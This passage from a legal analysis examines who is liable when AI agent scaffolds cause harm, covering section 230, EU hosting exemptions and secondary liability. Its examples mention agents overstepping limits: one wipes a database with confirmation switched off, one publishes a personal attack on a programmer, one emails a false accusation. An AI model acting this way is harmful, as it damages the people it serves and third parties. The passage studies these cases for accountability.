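IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper drawn from a working group of more than twenty lawyers, academics and officials, divides the supply chain more finely than the AI Act, which sorts companies mainly into providers and deployers. It separates *tooling providers*, who make the tools that agents call, from *platform providers*, who offer platforms for building agents, and *system providers*, who use those platforms to build them. Plug-in developers, framework developers and wrapper sellers therefore fall into separate categories. The paper calls these categories archetypes, and they have no legal force, but they would be a better starting point for legislation about scaffolds than the AI Act's because these developers control different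 things.

The working group listed how responsibilities are divided along this chain as a subject for further study. Most of its members thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases, though a victim may struggle to find out which company was at fault. In such a case, whether a company followed the voluntary framework could be useful evidence of whether it took reasonable care.

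### US frontier-model laws

The best-known American AI safety statutes regulate companies that train very large models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

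A scaffold developer trains no model and so falls outside both laws, no matter how many people use the scaffold or how dangerous its defaults are. Neither law would cover any of the developers in the four invented cases. Harms such as a wiped database, a defrauded pensioner or a personal attack on a programmer also fall far below California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

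The laws do cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which also write scaffolds, because of the models they train. California's count of operations includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so on a literal reading a company that downloads a frontier-sized model and retrains it slightly might be a frontier developer, even though it used very little computation of its own. The EU's one-third rule avoids this problem by measuring the modification separately.

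These laws may nevertheless affect scaffold developers in court. A frontier developer's report must describe the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Once a provider publishes a warning about how its model behaves, a scaffold developer who builds on that model will find it harder to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

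## Can a scaffold developer claim the immunity of an intermediary?

A scaffold developer with a weak answer to a negligence claim may have another defence. US and EU law protect *intermediaries*, companies that carry or host material that others supply, from many claims about it. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but, in the United States, generally not Facebook. A scaffold also passes on text from elsewhere, so its developer can try to claim the same protection. If the defence succeeded, the case would end without a court deciding whether the developer was careless or the software was defective.

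### Why intermediaries have protection

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a stranger's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. CompuServe, which did not moderate, had avoided liability in an earlier case. The two rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate. Congress removed that reason in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

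The other justification is the volume of messages that services carry. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court reasoned that no service could screen millions of messages, and that a service liable for each one would severely restrict what people could post. Kenneth Zeran lost even though he had told AOL about the false posts that were harming him, so a service keeps its protection after it receives a complaint. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* describes the case as influential for barring suits over a publisher's traditional decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter content.

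This reasoning applies better to some scaffold developers than to others. A company hosting agents for thousands of customers can't read every message the agents send, just as AOL couldn't read every post. But an agent's messages exist only because the company's software prompted a model to write them, whereas AOL's users wrote their own posts.

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law or intellectual property law. A separate provision protects services that block objectionable material in good faith, which helps developers who add content filters to their scaffolds.

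### The three-part test

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states set out the usual test. A defendant has immunity if:

1. it provides or uses an *interactive computer service*;
2. the claim rests on information that another *information content provider* supplied; and
3. the claim would hold the defendant responsible as that information's publisher or speaker.

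A scaffold developer has to satisfy all three conditions.

### Is a scaffold an interactive computer service?

The category of *access software provider* in *47 USC 230* seems to fit scaffolds closely. It covers providers of software or "enabling tools" that perform at least one of several functions, including filtering, allowing or disallowing content; picking, choosing, analysing or digesting it; and transmitting, searching, organising or translating it. A scaffold's permission check allows and disallows, its memory organises and searches, and a research agent picks and digests.

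However, the list does not include creating content. A developer who qualifies as an access software provider meets only the first condition and must still show that the words came from someone else.

Downloaded software may not meet even the first condition. To count as an *interactive computer service*, an access software provider must provide or enable "computer access by multiple users to a computer server". A hosted wrapper plainly does this, but a framework running a downloaded model on one person's laptop, with no outside connection, does not. Most frameworks fall between these, because they connect many users to a model provider's servers. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted that security software on customers' computers qualified because it fetched updates from Kaspersky's servers. The argument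 is at least as good for a framework that sends its users' requests to an API.

### Material contribution

An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. Two companies can therefore both be responsible for the same sentence, and a company that helped develop unlawful content has no immunity for it. Since nearly every website does something to its users' material, courts ask whether the defendant materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

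The leading example is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website required people looking for shared housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit held that section 230 did not protect the site for these questions and the matching, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law, but did protect it for whatever users wrote in a blank box for additional comments. A defendant that loses immunity can still win the case, as Roommates.com did four years later, when the court decided that housing discrimination law did not cover the choice of a roommate.

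*EZ Lynk* applied the test to software. The company sold a device that plugs into a car, with a phone app and a cloud service from which drivers could download programs to change how the car runs. Outsiders wrote the programs using free tools from EZ Lynk, and many of the programs disabled emissions controls. The US government sued under the Clean Air Act. A trial judge dismissed the claim, reasoning that EZ Lynk had only distributed other people's software. The Second Circuit revived it in August 2025 because the government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with two makers of these programs before launch and ran a support forum jointly with one of them. If that was true, EZ Lynk had sought out the makers of unlawful programs and was not a neutral intermediary.

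Eric Goldman, a law professor who tracks section 230 cases, objects that all app stores help developers make their apps compatible. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), he expects plaintiffs to exploit the ruling. His worry is fair, because the court relied heavily on early collaboration and said little about what the collaborators discussed. Courts could sensibly limit the ruling by asking whether the help concerned the unlawful feature. A scaffold developer could then safely publish one set of technical instructions for every plug-in author, but could not safely help an author get a password-stealing plug-in to work.

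### AI-written text: *Bouck* and *Suddeth*

On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal trial judge in California, reached opposite results in two cases about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Both cases concerned schemes to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta*, who had lost money on the shares, alleged that the scammers had used Meta's advertising tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to write variations on an advertiser's text. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, recounts a test in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad offering 10 per cent weekly returns. It produced ads with that offer and added other lines, including one about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck" through a "proven system". Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the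 scammers had supplied the offending content. Judge Seeborg answered that a service can keep its section 230 protection when it structures what users provide, but not when it creates the information itself. He said the wording was "still the creation of Meta", even though the scammers had inspired it.

In the Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), financial professionals complained that Meta had spread ads falsely showing them endorsing stocks. They did not blame Meta for writing the ads. Judge Seeborg dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it, because Meta's tools for promoting ads were neutral and the scammers alone had chosen to lie.

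In June the judge dismissed *Bouck* under a federal statute that bars many state-law class actions over false statements about securities. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, points out that the argument that got the plaintiffs past section 230 also defeated their claim. If Meta had helped write the lies, the case was about securities fraud, and the statute barred their state-law class action. The March ruling is one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, but it is the closest precedent for a wrapper that turns a user's rough request into finished text.

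### Whose words does a scaffold pass on?

In *Bouck*, Meta argued that the words came from its users. A scaffold developer can argue instead that they came from the model provider, a separate company that generated the text on its own servers. Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, writes that it is hotly debated whether section 230 protects AI output. On one view, the chatbot is itself the information content provider, so the company behind it has no immunity. Brown reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230 as a congressman, agrees. This view helps a scaffold developer, who can claim to be passing on the speech of "another" provider.

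The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues more broadly for protecting AI platforms whose features treat all content alike. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for recommending terrorist content. But the Court applied the law on aiding terrorism and did not interpret section 230, so the case supports the paper's comparison of platforms to a pipe only by analogy.

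The first of two weaknesses in the developer's argument is the phrase "in part". A scaffold assembles everything the model receives, including standing instructions that the scaffold's developer may have written. If those instructions tell a sales agent to warn customers about competitors' dishonesty, the developer has helped create any false accusations that follow, even though the model chose the words. A developer contributes nothing unlawful by telling the model to be brief and polite, or by writing a plain loop that sends text back and forth.

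The other weakness appears when the model runs on the user's own computer. The company that trained it never receives the request or sees the reply. A court would have to decide whether that company, the user or the scaffold developer "provided" the reply. The statute gives little help because it was written in 1996, when information online normally had a human author.

Some judges would narrow the protection even for material that other people wrote. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, which opposes narrowing it, discusses separate opinions in which two Ninth Circuit judges favour excluding algorithms tailored to individual users from the protection. Their approach could also apply to an agent that uses its memory of someone to decide which articles or products to show them.

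### Claims about design and action

Section 230 immunity also requires that the claim treat the developer as a publisher or speaker. Most claims about agents will not do so, because an agent that deletes files or spends money has not published anything.

In the main precedent, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the duty to design a safe product was separate from a publisher's duties, since Snap could have removed Snapchat's speed filter without reviewing or changing anyone's messages. A court later likewise refused to protect Meta from claims that Instagram's design features injure children, in a case discussed in Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*.

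A plaintiff can't avoid section 230 just by presenting a complaint about content as a design defect claim. In *Amy v. Apple* (2025), people whose childhood abuse appears in images stored on Apple's servers argued that Apple's failure to build a detection system was a defect. Goldman reports that the judge saw problems with that claim under section 230. The Ninth Circuit has also held that X is immune from some product liability claims over child sexual abuse material. On 18 May 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026).

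A developer's claim to immunity can be tested by asking whether the developer could have met the alleged duty without judging what anybody wrote. In Case C, the framework shipped with confirmation switched off. Its author could have switched confirmation on without reading any content, so section 230 would not protect the author from a claim over the wiped database. A duty to make a scaffold recognise and block defamatory sentences would require its developer to act much more like an editor.

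The attack on Scott Shambaugh is harder to classify. He could argue that OpenClaw should have held every public post for the operator's approval. Deciding whether to publish is a classic function of a publisher, which favours the developers. But the operator would make that decision, and the developers would only have to build the approval step. That makes the claim closer to *Lemmon* than to *Amy*, though a court could reasonably disagree.

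Laws about conduct lead to a similar result. In August 2026, Mike Masnick reported on the technology blog Techdirt that the Ninth Circuit had ruled that a person, not an agentic tool, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. He thought the difficult part was working out which person. A developer found to be that person would have to answer for an intrusion, and section 230 would help little.

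### How much the protection is worth

For a small developer, the main benefit of section 230 is a quick end to the case. Gathering evidence and preparing for trial can cost more than the developer earns from the software. But immunity is a defence, and the Second Circuit allows early dismissal on that basis only when the complaint itself shows that the defence applies. Scaffold developers will often need evidence about who wrote which instructions, which takes time to collect.

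On 10 August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that a company can't appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it immunity under section 230. The ruling makes mistaken denials more expensive. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) called the decision misguided in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* and warned that it would hurt small services as well as big ones.

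AI companies have not always claimed immunity under section 230. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not raised it when a family sued over its chatbot. In a suit filed in March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers allege that xAI's chatbot Grok turned their photographs into sexual images. The case may produce a ruling on whether section 230 covers a model provider's own output, and Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects it to test the statute's limits.

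The Supreme Court or Congress could change the law first. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in August, Meta asked the Court to review a Nevada case and decide what it means to treat a service as a publisher. Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from section 230 immunity, and the *PROTECT Act* (2026), a House bill drafted in January, would repeal the section altogether. Repeal would matter most to code hosts and plug-in registries, which now have the strongest claim to immunity, and would change almost nothing for a framework developer facing a claim about a dangerous default.

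### The EU's exemptions

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online intermediaries, protects particular activities. Two of its exemptions could matter here.

**Mere conduit** covers a service that transmits information a user supplies, or that provides access to a network. The service must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. A provider that meets these conditions keeps the exemption even if it knows that something illegal is passing through.

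**Hosting** means storing information at a user's request. The host is not liable while it has no actual knowledge of the illegal content or activity. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access to it. A complaint gives the host knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A European host that ignored such a complaint would risk losing its exemption, whereas US law allowed AOL to ignore Kenneth Zeran.

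Hosts have no general duty to monitor what they store, and they do not lose the exemption merely by voluntarily looking for illegal material. They can lose it by taking an active role that gives them knowledge of the content or control over it. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice gave the example of a marketplace that helps sellers improve or promote their listings. The court held in 2021 that automatic indexing and recommendations did not by themselves give YouTube the necessary knowledge. EU law therefore also distinguishes carrying content from shaping it, but EU courts consider the host's role and knowledge, while US courts consider its contribution to the illegality.

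These exemptions apply to services that transmit or store information provided by their users. Someone who publishes a framework for others to run on their own machines does neither, so the exemptions don't apply. They usually don't cover the text a hosted agent produces either, because that text usually doesn't come from a user.

The Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The software had confused the publishers with disreputable companies. As Glyn Moody reported on Techdirt in July 2026, the court treated the overview as Google's own content because, unlike a list of search results, it contained original statements. The exemptions would not have prevented an injunction anyway, because they still allow courts to order a service to stop an infringement. But the court's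 reasoning would also undermine a claim to the hosting exemption in a suit for damages.

### Copyright and code hosts

Section 230 doesn't cover intellectual property claims, so a US code host relies on section 512 of the Copyright Act when a user uploads somebody else's copyrighted code. A host owes no damages for infringing material that a user stored if the host did not know about the infringement, removes the material promptly after a proper notice, and has a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. It must also register a contact for notices, and it can't profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. The uploader can dispute a removal. Section 512 applies only to copyright claims, so it doesn't protect a host or a scaffold developer against a claim that an agent leaked a file or emptied an account.

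### Four examples

A router that sends each customer's request to the model the customer picked and returns the reply unchanged has a strong case for immunity under section 230 if a reply defames someone. It operates a server for many users, it wrote none of the words, and a defamation claim would treat it as their publisher. A federal judge in Rhode Island reasoned in 2025 that a passive service for sending tips to the police had no immunity because it was not a publisher, but Goldman is right that section 230 protects conduits as much as hosts. In the EU the router is probably a mere conduit. Its position weakens if it chooses the model, because it then arguably chooses who receives the request, and weakens further if it adds its own instructions. Neither law excuses the router for leaking customers' data through its own poor security.

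A developer whose framework supplies an agent's standing instructions is responsible for those instructions, because they are the developer's own words. Responsibility for the model's replies depends on what the instructions are. OpenClaw's default personality file included an instruction to ask before acting externally when in doubt, which contributes nothing to a defamatory post. An instruction to shame anyone who rejected the agent's work would contribute a great deal, and its author should lose section 230 immunity for the attacks that followed. That immunity doesn't apply to a complaint about a missing permission check, however harmless the instructions are. The EU exemptions don't cover a framework that users run themselves.

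**A hosted wrapper whose agent sends a defamatory email.** A customer of the office assistant in Case B asks it to chase an unpaid invoice. The agent confuses two names in its records and emails the debtor that the debtor's accountant stole the money. The company hosting the assistant should not have immunity, because its customer never made the accusation and its own software selected the records, requested the text and sent the result. Although the model provider's system chose the words, under *Bouck*'s reasoning a business that offers to write for its customers is at least partly responsible for what it writes. The Munich decision suggests the same answer in the EU. If the customer had dictated the accusation and the agent had sent it word for word, the company would be acting as an ordinary email service and should keep its US protection.

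The accountant would still have to prove defamation. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, notes that in May 2025 a Georgia court applied traditional defamation law and ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and did not believe the claim. The debtor in this example sees an ordinary business email with no such warning, and so has more reason to believe it.

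If a stranger's plug-in steals passwords and a victim sues the registry that listed it, Section 230 probably protects the registry, provided that software counts as "information". The Second Circuit left that question undecided in *EZ Lynk*, but noted that two other appeals courts had held that it does. One of those cases involved a malicious program that a user posted in an AOL chatroom, and the other involved a malicious app in Apple's App Store. In the Apple case, the Ninth Circuit also treated approving an app and failing to remove it as publishing decisions. The registry would lose its protection if it had recruited the plug-in's author and helped to make the theft work.

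In the EU, the registry is a host. It is not liable to the victim for a theft that happens before it knows about the plug-in, but it must act quickly once someone sends a precise report with evidence of the theft. A vague warning that people could misuse the plug-in would not be enough. Registries also remove plug-ins under their own rules, often without a legal duty to.

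## Tools with lawful uses and tools made for wrongdoing

Intermediary immunity concerns material that somebody else supplied. When a criminal uses a scaffold, its developer may instead be accused of becoming an accomplice by releasing the software. This is a claim of secondary liability, and it usually depends on what the developer knew and intended. A shop that sells kitchen knives can be fairly sure that some buyer will eventually stab someone, but no court would treat the shop as a party to the stabbing for that reason alone. A court might well do so if the buyer had told the shop about the plan before buying the knife.

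In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, considered how far this liability extends as a product changes hands. Peoni sold counterfeit notes to a man who resold them, and prosecutors charged Peoni with helping the last buyer possess them. Peoni knew the first buyer might resell the notes but had no stake in the second sale. Hand reversed the conviction because an accomplice must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". American judges still quote that line. A scaffold may pass through many more hands than Peoni's notes did, and unlike counterfeit money it has lawful uses.

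### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

Copyright cases supply much of the American law on *dual-use tools*, which have substantial lawful uses but can also help people do wrong. In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because its owners were taping films from television. Sony could not see or stop what anyone recorded, and its dealings with customers ended at the sale. The studios argued that Sony sold the machine knowing that customers would use it to copy the studios' films.

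In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony. It borrowed a rule from patent law and held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Betamax owners mostly recorded programmes to watch once at a more convenient time, which the Court considered fair use, and some broadcasters did not object to home taping. Any general-purpose agent framework would easily pass the Court's test.

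The *Sony* test concerns the product and offers little guidance on a seller who wants customers to break the law. Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, and earned money from advertisements. A study for the film studios found that nearly 90 per cent of the files available on one network were copyrighted works. The companies ran no central index of the files and generally didn't know who was copying what, so the lower courts cleared them under *Sony*. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Under its rule, which lawyers call *inducement*, anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, if clear expression or other affirmative steps show that object.

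The evidence against Grokster and StreamCast was strong. They had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had closed after losing in court. They had not tried to develop a filter, and their advertising revenue grew as people used the software more, mostly for piracy. Grokster shut down and agreed to pay $50 million, and a trial judge later found StreamCast liable.

In a footnote, the Court added that a missing filter would not be enough by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses. On that reasoning, shipping a framework with confirmation switched off, as the author in Case C did, does not amount to inducement. It would look much worse if the author also advertised that the agent never asks questions.

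The Court narrowed liability again in a case about Cox Communications, an American internet provider. A monitoring company had sent Cox over 160,000 notices linking its subscribers' connections to suspected piracy, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Over about two years, Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement and more than 600,000 for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the damages to be recalculated but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had supplied a service knowing customers would use it to infringe.

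On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) explains that a service provider is now liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, which a claimant must prove by showing that the provider induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* describes a tailored service as one with no real commercial use beyond piracy. Cox had forbidden infringement in its contracts, sent warnings and suspended some customers. The Court held that "mere knowledge" of what customers would do was not enough.

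All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but only seven backed the majority opinion, written by Justice Clarence Thomas, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that the majority opinion "needlessly curtails secondary liability", as quoted in Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). She would have decided the case on the narrower ground that the facts did not show the necessary intent. She wanted to leave other forms of secondary liability available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, had argued for a similar position.

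Sotomayor's disagreement with the majority could matter to a scaffold developer. Suppose a customer tells the developer's support staff that he is building an agent to copy and resell a publisher's textbooks, and they help him get it running. The scaffold has many lawful uses, and nobody encouraged him to infringe. Under the majority's rule, the publisher would have to argue that the technical help was itself inducement. Under Sotomayor's approach, it could argue that the staff knew about a particular wrong and assisted it. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case*, a commentary on the ruling, warns that the majority's simple rule may be complicated to apply, as the textbook example suggests.

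Copyright rules guide courts in other areas of law but do not bind them. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) explains that the Copyright Act has no provision on contributory infringement, so the Supreme Court has often drawn on patent law to fill the gap. A judge deciding whether a developer assisted fraud or a computer intrusion starts from another statute or the common law, and may find *Cox* persuasive or irrelevant.

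### Aiding and abetting

Outside copyright, an injured person usually has to show that the developer knowingly gave substantial help to the wrongdoer. That help can consist of ordinary services, as it did in *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), the leading civil case. Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, typed his letters and kept the accounts for his sales of stolen goods. He killed a homeowner who caught him during a burglary. Hamilton wasn't there and had no part in planning the burglary, but a federal appeals court held her liable for the death because she had knowingly helped run the burglary business for years and violence was a foreseeable consequence of it.

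The Supreme Court used *Halberstam* as its starting point in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for Islamic State had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group used their sites to recruit and raise money. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies and their recommendation software had treated Islamic State like any other user, and the family could not connect the companies' services to the attack. The Court wanted more evidence that a defendant had meant to help when that connection was weaker.

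In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of knowing that certain dealers sold to traffickers, who armed the drug cartels. US law shields gun makers from most suits of this kind, so Mexico had to allege that they had aided the dealers' crimes. The Court again ruled unanimously for the defendants. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies assisted. Most of the companies sold to wholesalers, not dealers, and declining to police the dealers did not count as helping them. Mexico also complained that the companies designed some guns to appeal to cartel members, such as a pistol named after the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Justice Elena Kagan replied that law-abiding buyers might want them too.

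By contrast, in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor in South Carolina far more morphine than a medical practice could use. The company had encouraged bulk orders with discounts. A jury could find that it shared the doctor's purpose, based on what it knew about him and what it did to increase his purchases.

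The author in Case A had no reason to suspect the user who defrauded the pensioners, and so is in a stronger position than the gun makers. A developer who helps a customer adapt an agent to deceive elderly people would be closer to Linda Hamilton's position. Agents arguably give a criminal more help than a social network does, because they carry out the work, but substantial help does not make someone an accomplice without the required knowledge and intent. A careless developer may still face a negligence claim, which does not require an intent to help anyone.

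### Tornado Cash

Prosecutors can sometimes charge a developer with running a criminal business, without having to prove that the developer was an accomplice to somebody else's crime. Roman Storm and two co-founders developed Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, in 2019. The law firm Mayer Brown explains that users paid cryptocurrency into a common pool and later withdrew it to a different address, which broke the public trail between sender and recipient. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, pooled the cryptocurrency. Nobody could change these contracts, and the founders never held the users' money.

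People who wanted financial privacy used the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, and so did thieves. The Lazarus Group, a group of North Korean hackers, used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars stolen from the online game Axie Infinity. US prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the mixer's developers, with three counts of conspiracy, and a New York jury reached a split verdict on 6 August 2025.

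| Conspiracy charge | Jury's decision | Position in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating an unlicensed money-transmitting business | Guilty | Storm's motion for acquittal undecided; maximum sentence five years |
| Laundering money | No verdict | Retrial set for 26 April 2027 |
| Violating sanctions | No verdict | Retrial set for 26 April 2027 |

Storm filed the motion for acquittal in September 2025, arguing that failing to prevent a bad act differs from agreeing to assist it. Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard argument in April 2026 but signalled that she might not rule soon, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. She moved the retrial from October to April 2027 with the motion still pending. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) puts the maximum sentence on the two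 unresolved charges at 40 years.

Despite the offence's name, the case against Storm did not depend on a missing licence. *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that sides with the defence, identifies the provision as section 1960(b)(1)(C) of the federal criminal code. It covers a business that transmits money its operator knows to come from crime. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Storm agreed to run such a business and knew where the money came from, but not that he wanted the hackers to succeed.

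A central question was therefore whether Storm still controlled the service. The defence said that the contracts ran by themselves and that users always controlled their own funds, so Storm was not transmitting anything. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the founders paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service as untraceable and kept it running. Storm allegedly kept running it even after the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for the theft. The defence pointed to efforts to block users in certain places, while prosecutors said he chose not to adopt strong safeguards. Mayer Brown infers that the jury was not persuaded by Storm's claim that he lacked control. That is plausible for the count on which it convicted him, but the jury gave no reasons and could not agree on the other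 two counts.

Profit mattered as evidence of motive. Prosecutors said the founders cashed out more than $12 million and that the large criminal transfers benefited the business, much as piracy increased Grokster's advertising revenue. Storm complains of a double standard because Chainalysis, an analytics firm that helped the government build its case, earned fees in 2022 by helping users withdraw from the mixer. Fees alone are weak evidence of guilt, since lawful businesses earn them too. They are stronger evidence when someone knows that particular stolen funds are arriving and keeps running the service.

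A different court treated the unchangeable code separately from the business around it. The US Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, but a federal appeals court held in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, partly because Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not "property" under the sanctions law. The law firm Willkie (2025) reports that the government then removed the sanctions. A downloaded framework resembles those contracts in one important way, since its author can't recall it, while a hosted wrapper is much more like the business.

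Storm's lawyers cite *Cox* to argue for his acquittal. Prosecutors replied in a letter reported by Inner City Press (2026) that his conduct "bears no resemblance to the conduct at issue in Cox". The prosecutors have the better argument on the count on which the jury convicted him, because Congress made knowing transmission an offence, whereas *Cox* concerned when knowledge is enough for liability under copyright law. *Cox* may help Storm more with the remaining charges, where the parties dispute whether he joined a plan to launder money or evade sanctions.

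Developers can also face prosecution in more than one country. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, another co-founder, in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison.

### Offences of supplying hacking tools

Some countries punish the supply of a tool even if nobody goes on to commit a crime with it. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, provides a model in Article 6. It asks member countries to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program that is:

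1. designed or adapted *primarily* for committing computer crimes such as illegal access or data interference; and
2. supplied intentionally, without right, and with intent that someone use it for such a crime.

The article also covers stolen passwords and access codes. It states that countries should not read it as punishing people who supply tools for authorised testing or protecting a computer system. Countries may opt out of much of the article, but not the part about selling and distributing passwords.

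Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader in one respect, because it covers some suppliers who don't want their tools misused. A person commits an offence by making, adapting or supplying an article (which includes a program) with the intention that someone use it for a computer crime, or by supplying one believing that it is likely to be used that way. The maximum prison sentence is two years, and the section has no express exception for security research.

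How broad the offence is depends on what "likely" refers to. Suppose 10,000 people download a testing tool and one in a thousand will misuse it. The chance that any particular copy will help a criminal is 0.1 per cent, which nobody would call likely. But the chance that at least one copy will do so is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

If the question concerned all copies of a tool together, almost everyone who publishes a popular security tool would be committing an offence. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance takes a more sensible reading, directing prosecutors to consider whether a tool is widely used for legitimate purposes and sold through legitimate channels, and whether it was developed solely to commit offences. The guidance does not bind courts. A developer who supplies a customer after learning of that customer's plans also can't rely on the other 9,999 customers' lawful use.

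Calling a product a testing tool does not protect its seller if the seller and customers know otherwise. As a teenager in England, Adam Mudd created Titanium Stresser, a paid service that flooded websites with traffic. Sellers often describe such services as tests of whether a site can cope with heavy use. Customers used Mudd's service for more than 1.7 million attacks. He pleaded guilty to charges that included supplying an article for use in computer crime, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to two years' detention.

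American prosecutors can charge similar conduct as aiding and abetting. Taylor Huddleston, a programmer, wrote and sold NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. IT departments routinely use such software, but Huddleston advertised his on a forum popular with hackers, and buyers used it to spy on people. He pleaded guilty to aiding computer intrusions and received a 33-month prison sentence in 2018. Because remote control was an ordinary function, the case depended heavily on what he knew and where he looked for customers.

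### Is code speech?

A developer accused of supplying an unlawful tool may argue that the US Constitution protects source code as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the government required an export licence for encryption software. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that programmers use source code to express ideas and that this licensing scheme unlawfully restrained speech before publication. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed the rules, and no final ruling followed, so the opinion is not binding.

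*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows the limits of the defence. Film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, under the law against tools that circumvent copy protection after he posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech, but held that the government may regulate what a program does when a computer runs it, if the rule serves a substantial interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The court upheld an order against posting the program or knowingly linking to copies of it.

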